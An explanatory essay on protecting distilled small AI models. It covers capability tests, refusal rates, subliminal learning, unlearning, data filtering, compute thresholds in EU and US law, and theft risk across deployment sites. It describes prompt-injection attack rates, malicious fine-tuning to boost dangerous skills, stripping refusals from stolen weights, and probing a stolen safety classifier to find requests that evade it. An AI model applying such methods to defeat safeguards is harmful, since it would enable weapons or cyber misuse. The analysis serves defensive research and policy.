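Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a set of security and safety measures. It had released the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 under the stricter ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use biological weapons.

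Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes direct but fairly light testing. The company ran only automated tests, without trials on human participants, expert attempts to draw out dangerous help or testing by governments. It compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, which it had already released under ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower on three of five biology tests, but the other results were mixed. On one long virology task it scored 0.76, against 0.60 for Sonnet 4 and 0.85 for Opus 4.1, but on a similar task it scored 0.17 against Sonnet 4's 0.58. On CyBench, it solved 15 of 32 hacking challenges, while Sonnet 4 solved 22.

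A year later, in October 2026, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a small model it treats as dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards. Anthropic treats it as meeting the CB-1 threshold, which covers giving someone with a basic technical background significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. That threshold is close to the ASL-3 description that Haiku 4.5 fell short of. On four automated tests, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than the mid-sized Sonnet 5, and below Opus 5.

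OpenAI rates dangerous capability as High or, above that, Critical. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three sizes of that model, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The next generation added a larger model, Astra, which became OpenAI's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for its two cheaper siblings, in per cent:

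| Test | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | Threshold for High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.1 | 50.6 | 31 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 34.9 | 44.4 | 54 |
| Unwritten lab knowledge | 69.2 | 79.2 | 80 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 38.6 | 45.3 | 36.4 |
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 43.4 | 81.7 | None |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws) | 34.2 | 66.3 | None |
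| ExploitGym (building working attacks) | 11.6 | 22.1 | None |

Luna, the cheapest of the three, scores 79 to 97 per cent as high as Sol on the biology tests but only about half as high on the cyber tests. Its ExploitBench score may also overstate its ability, since OpenAI suspects that the models were trained on some of the flaws used in that test. When the company used only recently disclosed flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time, Sol succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, and Luna never succeeded.

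The biology tests consist mainly of short-answer questions, while building an attack takes many steps that all have to work. Students also tend to fall further behind their teachers on long tasks, so the pattern is not surprising. Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended biology research. A small model therefore seems much closer to larger models in the same family at giving advice than at carrying out an attack on its own. This gap is not very reassuring in biology, because the High and CB-1 thresholds concern advice to people who lack expertise.

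### Tested directly or cleared by comparison

Companies test small models directly for the lower of these thresholds, but often rule out the higher one by pointing to a larger model.

| Model | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below ASL-3, on automated tests and comparison with Sonnet 4 | Ran the ASL-4 biology tests; scored below Sonnet 4 on all of them |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as CB-1; three automated tests | Ruled out because Opus 5.5 is below it |
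| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Treated as CB-1; four automated tests | Ruled out because several more capable models are below it |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Treated as High in biology and cyber | In cyber, ruled out because Sol is below it |
| GPT-6 Luna | Treated as High in biology and cyber | In biology, excused from testing because it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol; in cyber, tested directly |

The reasoning is that if a large model is below a threshold, a weaker small model is below it too. This saves a lot of expensive testing and is usually sensible. But it assumes that the small model is weaker at everything that matters for the threshold, and the companies' own results include exceptions. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it was poor at using those predictions to design new ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did better than Sol on OpenAI's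 test of unwritten lab knowledge, although that test has only 60 questions and the difference may be noise. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 against Sonnet 4.5's 0.42 on one part of a test about screening DNA orders.

A student can outperform its teacher on a narrow task if its training concentrates on that task. A company that distills a model for biology research, for example, shouldn't judge it safe just because its general-purpose teacher was judged safe.

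The comparison also can clear a small model only when the large model is below the threshold. Once Astra, its newest large model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI could no longer use it to clear Sol and Luna. OpenAI tested the two small models directly and judged from the evidence as a whole that both were below Critical. As the largest models cross more thresholds, companies will have to test their small models directly more often.

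Google's documents are harder to use for this purpose. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is a safety report on a large model, with separate assessments for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, covers a recent small model. The two models come from different generations, so a comparison couldn't separate the effect of size from a generation of progress.

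### What a thief could add

These tests measure the model as the company built it, but a thief can change it. OpenAI acknowledges that the results are a lower bound on the model's capabilities even for ordinary users, because better prompts, longer runs or further training could bring out more.

Companies partly deal with this by testing versions of a model that do not refuse. Anthropic tested several such versions of Haiku 4.5 and reported the scores of whichever version did best on most tests. The released version did not score significantly worse, so refusals probably did not lower its scores much. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restraints. But removing refusals does not train a model on the dangerous task, and a thief with the weights could do that training too.

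OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss before releasing the model's weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text.

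The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below High in both fields. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests of the larger model and agreed that it had not reached High. Another open model already scored at or near the larger model's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI cited these findings in deciding to release the weights.

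OpenAI's test is a much better guide to the harm theft could do than an ordinary system card. OpenAI used its own training software and expertise, which few thieves could match, though a rival developer or a state-backed laboratory might. The test can't cover everything, because someone may later find a better training method and use it on weights that are still in circulation.

The reassuring result is also out of date. Thirteen months later, OpenAI treated Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, as High without any malicious training. A thief who wants that level of help no longer has to make the model more capable and only has to stop it from refusing. An equivalent study today would test whether further training could raise a model like Luna to Critical. In cybersecurity, the gap between Luna and Astra suggests this would be hard. It would be easier for a thief who had also stolen a store of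 the larger model's answers, because the thief could continue the company's distillation using only the answers on dangerous subjects.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. A researcher instructs a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then has it write something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers. The researcher trains a student on the numbers, which never mention cats, and asks about its favourite animal. The student sometimes answers "cat", and it may even start to make puns about cats.

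Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and showed it in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a 4-billion-weight Gemma model. In the basic experiment, the teacher and student start as the same model, which appears to be essential to the effect.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and that some training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For small changes, the change in a model's output is roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. Now train the student to match the teacher's outputs on any text at all. If the loss is the squared difference between their outputs, the first training step changes the student's weights by

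s = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

s · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, whatever the text is about. So training the student to match the teacher on lists of numbers can move the student's weights towards the teacher's, including the part of the change that concerns cats. If the student had started with different weights, its sensitivities would also be different, and the calculation wouldn't guarantee a non-negative result.

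This argument explains the direction of the effect but not its strength, and the effect could be too small to notice. It also applies only loosely to a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, since the prompt did not change its weights. The argument then holds only if some small change in the weights would have the same effect as the prompt.

According to the title of the 2026 follow-up, subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that saves memory by freezing a model's original weights and training a much smaller set of additional ones. If so, a company that trains all of a student's weights has much less to worry about. But the researchers concentrated on open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The explanation is therefore hardest to check for the GPT models, in which the effect was most reliable.

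The risk looks low for most in-house distillation, because a small student doesn't have the same starting weights as a large teacher. The exceptions are pruned students and students like Xiaomi's, which share their teachers' starting weights. If a company finds a bad tendency in the teacher of such a student, deleting every example that shows the tendency may not protect the student.

### Do refusals survive?

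The smaller models refuse harmful requests about as often as larger ones in the same family. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.4 per cent of plainly harmful requests, Sonnet 4.5 to 99.3 and Opus 4.1 to 98.8. A year later, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3 per cent of a harder set of harmful coding requests, compared with 81.0 for Opus 5.5 and 88.5 for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Luna safely answered 98.5 per cent of severe biology requests, while Sol and Astra each safely answered 99.8 per cent.

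Small models are easier to trick than large ones. Anthropic tested its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 7.1 per cent of cases against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 per cent against Opus 5.5. When Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen, they succeeded in 24.4 per cent. Haiku 5.5 is still much more robust than Haiku 4.5, against which attackers succeeded in 83.2 per cent of cases overall, so small size alone doesn't prevent a model from becoming robust.

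None of these figures shows that refusals pass from teacher to student, because companies also give their small models separate safety training. Anthropic says it gave Haiku 5.5 substantial further training to bring its behaviour into line with the company's values. A better test would measure a student's refusals after distillation but before any such training.

Some earlier distillation experiments suggest what that test would find. Refusing is a habit, like the reasoning in Spanish that most of Piskorz and colleagues' students copied, so a student should learn it readily if the training data include refusals. But a company that distills mathematics and coding will have few refusals in its data, and the student may even lose some of the caution it started with. The company could probably restore that caution through distillation, as Thinking Machines largely did with its model's ability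 to follow instructions. It would only need to add harmful requests to the prompts and have a well-behaved teacher respond to them.

Companies keep versions of their models that do not refuse requests, for use in safety testing. An engineer may be tempted to use one of these as the teacher because no training examples would be lost to refusals. The student would then learn to comply with every request, and would also learn from dangerous answers that the ordinary teacher would have withheld.

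Even when the student fully inherits the teacher's refusals, they offer little protection if the student is stolen, because a thief can train them away. Lasting protection would require a student that lacks the dangerous skill altogether.

### Leaving a skill behind

Distillation can help produce a student that lacks a dangerous skill. Existing methods for removing a skill from a finished model, known as unlearning, mostly teach the model not to show it. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a few steps of fine-tuning bring the skill back.

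Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model that had unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never been trained on it. The imitating model behaved correctly, but the knowledge was not securely removed, because fine-tuning could quickly undo the change. They then applied ordinary unlearning to a model and used it as the teacher for a student that started from random weights. This student learned the desired behaviour without acquiring the suppressed skill.

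This makes sense because a fresh student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which the suppressed skill no longer affects even though it remains in the teacher's weights. An existing model used as the student brings its own hidden knowledge, and nothing in the training requires it to forget. Subliminal learning is consistent with this, since what a student learns beyond the visible content of its training data depends largely on its starting weights.

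Many students, including the small Qwen3 models and those distilled from R1, start from pretrained models. Any dangerous knowledge in those pretrained models would survive distillation, even from the most carefully cleaned teacher. A student made by pruning the teacher would be worse still, because it would inherit some of the weights that store the teacher's suppressed skills.

Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer applies unlearning to a model, makes a copy, damages the copy by adding random noise to its weights, and then repairs it by training it to match the undamaged model's outputs. The repair restores the skills that appear in those outputs. The suppressed skill doesn't appear in them, so the copy isn't trained to recover it. Adding more noise destroys more of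 the suppressed skill but lengthens the repair. The method made unlearning more robust on WMDP, a set of test questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction.

If a company is distilling anyway, the extra work that unlearning adds depends on whether it is applied to the teacher or the student. The assumed teacher, with a trillion weights, takes about 2 trillion operations per token to run if it uses all its weights, while training the 20-billion-weight student takes about 120 billion. If the company applies unlearning to the teacher, it can't use the outputs it has already saved and must run the whole teacher again, which takes 94 per cent of the combined computation. The team that holds the teacher's weights would also have to do the unlearning, and would then have another version to guard.

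It would take less computation to distill the student normally and then apply UNDO to it. Both the undamaged model and the noisy copy would then have 20 billion weights, and the repair would take about 160 billion operations per token, less than a tenth as many as repeating the distillation. The company could apply UNDO without using the teacher, but it would have to protect the student as a dangerous model until the cleaning was finished.

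Unlearning is more promising for biology than for cybersecurity. Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses is fairly separate from the rest of what a model knows, and few customers would miss it. Attacking software draws on the same abilities as writing and repairing it, which many customers are paying for. Unlearning also can't stop a thief from teaching the model the skill again from scratch, with textbooks or another model's answers, although this takes more work than recovering knowledge the model still has.

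### Filtering the distillation data

A company can also keep dangerous material out of the student's training data. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe filtering training data with classifiers, small models that sort text into categories. In distillation, the company also chooses the teacher's prompts. If it leaves out questions about dangerous pathogens, few of the teacher's answers will discuss them.

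The filter's errors matter more than its average accuracy. If 0.5 per cent of 800,000 answers are dangerous, and the filter catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly removes 2 per cent of the rest, it misses about 200 of the 4,000 dangerous answers and removes nearly 16,000 harmless ones. Most of the harmless losses will probably be in biology and chemistry, so the student gets worse at legitimate uses of those subjects. The student may not learn much from the 200 dangerous answers that remain, since Gudibande and colleagues used about 6,000 examples even for simple factual questions.

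Saved probabilities are harder to filter than text because they can carry information about examples the company has removed, as with the missing 3s in Hinton and colleagues' experiment. A dangerous laboratory procedure is far more complicated than the shape of a digit, so a student is unlikely to reconstruct one this way. But a company that relies on filtering should still fine-tune the finished student on the removed subject for a while and then test it, since a skill that returns after a few steps had not been fully removed.

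## Which students need the same protection as the teacher?

A student needs the same protection as its teacher if a thief could do about as much harm with it. The best evidence is how the student performs on dangerous tasks, and AI companies' policies mostly rely on such tests. Laws mostly use the computing power spent on training, which is easier to check. New York lawmakers also wrote a rule covering models distilled from a frontier model (one of the largest and most advanced), but dropped it before it took effect.

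### Going by what the student can do

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 lists capability thresholds and the protection required at each one. It covers the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
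| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
| Do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, for example in AI | Ambitious security research and full logging of critical AI development | Roughly SL4, with controls on even the most trusted insiders |

Anthropic does not promise to follow the last column if other developers do not, because it thinks that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy originally committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Under the current plan, a student could cross the second threshold with much the same security it had at the first.

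OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. None of these schemes gives a model weaker protection for being small or distilled. A student can even cross a threshold that its teacher has not reached. Anthropic will treat its research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If a teacher could do the work at ten times the cost of the staff, and its student could do it equally well at the same cost as the staff, only the student would meet this test.

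A student may get little risk analysis of its own. Anthropic publishes a risk analysis of a newly released model outside its regular reports only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Few students are, so most will not be covered until the next regular report, which may group similar models together.

The EU combines capability with other criteria. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out voluntary commitments for developers of the most powerful models. A developer that signs must decide which attackers its security should stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The attackers must at least include insiders and a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and €1 million, which is close to RAND's SL3. These duties last until the developer securely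 deletes the weights or the weights become publicly downloadable.

The Code also lets a company skip outside evaluation of a student that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a model it has already assessed. A student qualifies if it scores no higher on quick tests and the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, uses the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and bases its case for the smaller models on its assessment of Opus.

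The shortcut reduces testing but does not remove the security commitment. A student that runs on phones while its teacher stays in a data centre may not qualify for the shortcut, because Samwald and colleagues list a model's distribution and its exposure to theft among the sources of risk. If the teacher no longer counts as safe, the company has six months to find another model for comparison or assess the student fully.

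### Going by training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate other models as posing such a risk. Whether a distilled student exceeds the threshold can depend on whether the operations used to train its teacher count toward the student's total.

Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a student's compute total includes the compute its teacher uses to write private training data for it, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher writes 100 answers and the company keeps only the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines do not mention teachers that only score text, but their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, so a company should probably count the compute used for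 scoring too.

Pruned students fall under a different rule because a company that builds a model from existing weights must include the compute that produced those weights. A pruned student's training total therefore includes all of the teacher's training compute, while the total for an equally capable student that started from random weights does not.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets a compute threshold ten times higher. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The law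 leaves out models below the compute threshold, but the state's technology department will recommend changes to the law's scope in an annual report, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Compute is a poor measure of what distillation adds. DeepSeek's R1 generated an estimated 4 billion tokens of examples for its students, as calculated earlier. Training the 32-billion-weight student on them once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, and generating them takes another 3 × 10²⁰. The total is about a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold, yet this training probably gave the student most of its skill at competition mathematics.

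The EU rule for companies that adapt someone else's model has the same weakness. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that distills a strong teacher into an existing open model would rarely use nearly that much.

### Going by descent

The 2025 State Assembly bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or a student made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model. In the version the governor signed that December, the distillation clause applied only if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

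Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms this. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications, and does not mention distillation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

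The old clause would have been hard to apply anyway. It covered the use of a larger model in supervised training of a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities", which left unclear whether a student with four-fifths of its teacher's score would qualify. It would not have covered the students that DeepSeek and Xiaomi make by combining specialist models, because the specialists are the same size as the student. A company could also have kept a small model outside the clause by distilling a frontier model into a medium-sized one and then distilling that into the small one, because the clause applied only to direct students of models above the compute threshold.

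The amendments also narrowed the duty to report theft. The bill as introduced required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, they must report a theft only if it leads to death or injury or causes harm on a catastrophic scale. Large developers must still publish how they secure "unreleased model weights". The act does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers a student that customers can use but not download.

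Inside a company, descent is still useful for deciding which models to test, because the developer always knows which model taught which. It can require every student of a frontier model to be tested before leaving the teacher's protected environment. The test results should then determine the student's long-term protection, regardless of its descent.

### One student under all the rules

Suppose the trillion-weight teacher uses all its weights for every token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The company trains a 20-billion-weight student from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. One trillion of those tokens are the best of eight trillion that the teacher generated. Generating all eight trillion took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. After some further training, the student can give a novice significant help with a biological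 weapon.

| Rule | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy based on capability | Help with a biological weapon | Needs the protections for that threshold |
| EU compute threshold | 1.72 × 10²⁵ operations, including discarded answers | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in the student's own training | Not a frontier model |
| RAISE bill as introduced | Distillation from a frontier model | A frontier model, if its capabilities are similar enough |

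The state laws do not mention the compute a teacher uses to write training data, but the student would stay below their threshold even if that compute counted. The EU result depends on how much text the teacher wrote, including text the company discarded. If the teacher had written only the trillion tokens that the company kept, total compute would be 3.2 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would no longer apply, even though the student could have been trained on the same text.

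A pruned version would change the legal result again, though none of these legal differences would matter to a thief. It would be far above the EU threshold because the teacher's training compute would count. It would probably also be a frontier model under the state laws if pruning is a "material modification" of the teacher.

### What deployment changes

The same student is easier to steal after release. A company can keep a teacher that only makes training data in one or two places, but customers want a cheap assistant to respond quickly wherever they are. Suppose the teacher is at two sites and the student at 30, and that each site independently has a 1 per cent chance of a successful theft in a year. If p is that chance and n is the number of sites, the chance of losing the model at least once is

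1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is about 2 per cent for the teacher and 26 per cent for the student. Real sites are not independent, since they often run the same software and one flaw could expose them all. But each new site brings its own administrators, suppliers and physical weaknesses, so fifty copies in one well-run building may be less of a problem than one copy in each of fifty buildings.

The student's smaller file makes this worse. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the 500-gigabyte teacher takes nearly seven minutes to copy, while the 10-gigabyte student takes eight seconds, which leaves little time to respond to an alarm. A strict egress limit does not help once the student has many users. If the student generates a trillion tokens a day across the 30 sites, each site sends out about 133 gigabytes of ordinary text a day, enough to hide 13 copies of the student.

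Some of those sites may belong to cloud partners, whose staff the developer cannot vet. A company that only hosts another developer's model is not a frontier developer under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So the developer would have to write the protection it wants into its contract with the partner, including the right to inspect the partner's systems and to receive proof of deletion when the contract ends.

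Old versions are another risk, because companies replace small models often and may forget a copy in a distant region. Samwald and colleagues require a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, which a company could also use to check that retired students have been deleted. The company could also plant decoys. The ASL-3 security plans that Anthropic published in 2024 include fake model weights, placed to expose intruders (Anthropic, 2026). Fake student files should work especially well at remote sites, where nobody has a good reason to open them.

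Once a student runs on customers' own devices, the company loses most of its control over the model. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips can delay a thief, but the thief has unlimited time with the hardware and needs to succeed only once. A company should therefore treat an on-device release as if it had published the weights.

### Does protection still matter once open models catch up?

A thief gains little by stealing a student if an equally good model is free to download. Samwald and colleagues accept this argument, and their security commitment exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with publicly available weights.

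How soon this happens depends on how far open models and the student each trail the best closed models. If open models are L months behind the frontier and the student is s months behind, the student stays ahead of open models for about L − s months. For example, if open models are nine months behind and a new student matches the best models of five months ago, the student keeps its advantage for about four months, while the best teacher would keep its advantage for nine. A student could therefore need strong protection only temporarily.

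Falling training costs also make a student less worth stealing over time. If a thief could train an equally good model for $20 million today, and that cost falls tenfold each year, stealing the student a year from now would save the thief at most $2 million. A well-funded group might then prefer to train its own model rather than risk being caught.

However, these estimates concern general ability, and theft is most worrying for particular dangerous skills. An open model could match a student on average and still be much worse at finding software flaws or troubleshooting virus experiments. Its developer may have filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, for instance. The Code's commitment doesn't define "inferior" further, so a company could rely on an overall score. A better rule would be to relax protection against a given danger only when an open model does as well as the student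 on the tests for that danger, after the same further training.

A capability also remains dangerous after it becomes common. If a free model can already help someone make a biological weapon, stealing another such model adds little risk, but the total risk remains high. Under its policy, Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create, but it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

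The amended RAISE Act is stricter in one respect. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source isn't another foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a frontier model's dangerous answer just because an open model would give the same one.

A leak could also weaken the duty to prevent further leaks. The exemption in the EU Code applies when weights are publicly available for download, even if the developer did not mean to release them. If a thief posted one company's student online, every company with a weaker model could claim the exemption.

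How quickly the danger fades depends on the field. When a strong hacking model becomes freely available, defenders can use it to find and fix the same flaws, so a stolen student of similar ability loses some of its value. Protecting people against a new virus is harder than patching software. The argument from open models is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, at least once defenders have had time to catch up.

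### A procedure for setting protection

A company could use three tiers for its students. The top tier is the teacher's own protection, the middle tier is about SL3, and the lowest is the ordinary security that a software company gives its products. Every new student starts in the top tier and moves down only after the company has done the following:

1. Train it further, then test it. Testers should put the student through the kind of malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Samwald and colleagues already expect testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. The company should test the finished version at its final precision, and repeat the tests if it changes either.
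2. Compare it with the thresholds. The company should add a margin to each score, because a thief may find a better training method later. A student that comes within the margin of a threshold should count as having crossed it.
3. Compare it with free models. They should get the same further training and take the same dangerous tests. The company can relax a student's protection only for the dangers on which a free model does at least as well.
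4. Count its copies. The count should include backups, retired versions, partners' machines and customers' devices. The company should also count how many organisations have administrators who could reach the weights.
5. Set the tier. The student's danger determines the tier, and the tier determines where it may run. If the company can't protect 30 sites at the required level, it should use fewer sites. It should not lower the tier because the student is already widespread.
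6. Set a review date. Six months is a reasonable maximum, which is also how often the EU Code calls for updated reports on a developer's most capable models. A new fine-tuning method, a strong open release or a plan to add a new partner should bring the review forward.

The order matters because commercial pressure is strongest in the last steps. If the company promises customers an on-device model before it has tested the student, the testers will know which result the company wants.

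### Three invented students

The following scores are invented. A score of 50 is the threshold for the teacher's level of protection, and the company uses a margin of 5 points. Each student's scores are for the danger on which it came closest to the threshold, which is biology for the assistant and cyberattacks for the coding model. Both teachers score above 50.

| | Narrow classifier | General assistant | Coding model |
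|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 300 million | 20 billion | 60 billion |
| Score as built | Can't do the task | 34 | 44 |
| Score after further training | 3 | 43 | 48 |
| Best free model after the same training | 45 | 45 | 31 |
| Planned locations | Customers' phones | 30 sites, three cloud partners | 12 sites, one cloud partner |
| Tier | Lowest | Middle | Top |
| Next review | Six months | Six months | Three months |

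The classifier sorts customers' emails into complaints, orders and questions. It learned from two million emails labelled by the teacher, a frontier model, but it learned almost nothing except how to sort them. The testers still have to check what the company built it from, because if the company fine-tuned a general language model, a thief could replace the sorting layer and get a small chatbot. In this case the chatbot would be far worse than free ones, so the company can put the classifier on phones.

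The decision would be different if the classifier's job were to spot dangerous requests to the teacher. It would be no better at biology than the email sorter, but a thief could test thousands of disguised requests on a private copy until some got past it, then send those to the real service. The company should keep such a classifier on its own servers. The email sorter's low tier does not apply to the teacher's other outputs, which may be far more valuable than its email labels.

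The general assistant is harder to assign to a tier. It scores 43 on the biology test, or 48 with the margin, which is just below the threshold, and the best free model already does slightly better. The company can move the assistant out of the top tier and use all 30 sites, provided the cloud partners meet the middle tier's requirements. Managers may also ask for a version that runs on laptops. Releasing one is defensible given the free model, but the company could never take those copies back if someone later found a training method that adds ten points. It would be wiser to wait for the next review, and to release only a version that has gone through robust unlearning of the dangerous biology.

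The coding model is the hardest case commercially. Its score of 48 is below the threshold, but adding the margin raises it to 53, and no free model comes close. The company should protect it like the teacher, even though it has far fewer weights and customers know it as the cheap option. The cloud partner can have a copy only if the partner meets the same standard. Otherwise, the partner's customers should send their requests to the company's own sites and accept slower answers.

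Unlearning is unlikely to help here, because hacking and ordinary programming overlap so much. The company could instead sell a weaker student in regions where it can't protect this one. At the review in three months, an open model may match the coding model on ordinary programming tests. That would not be enough to lower the tier, although the sales team will say there is nothing left to steal. The company should first give the open model the same further training and see whether it can carry out the same attacks.
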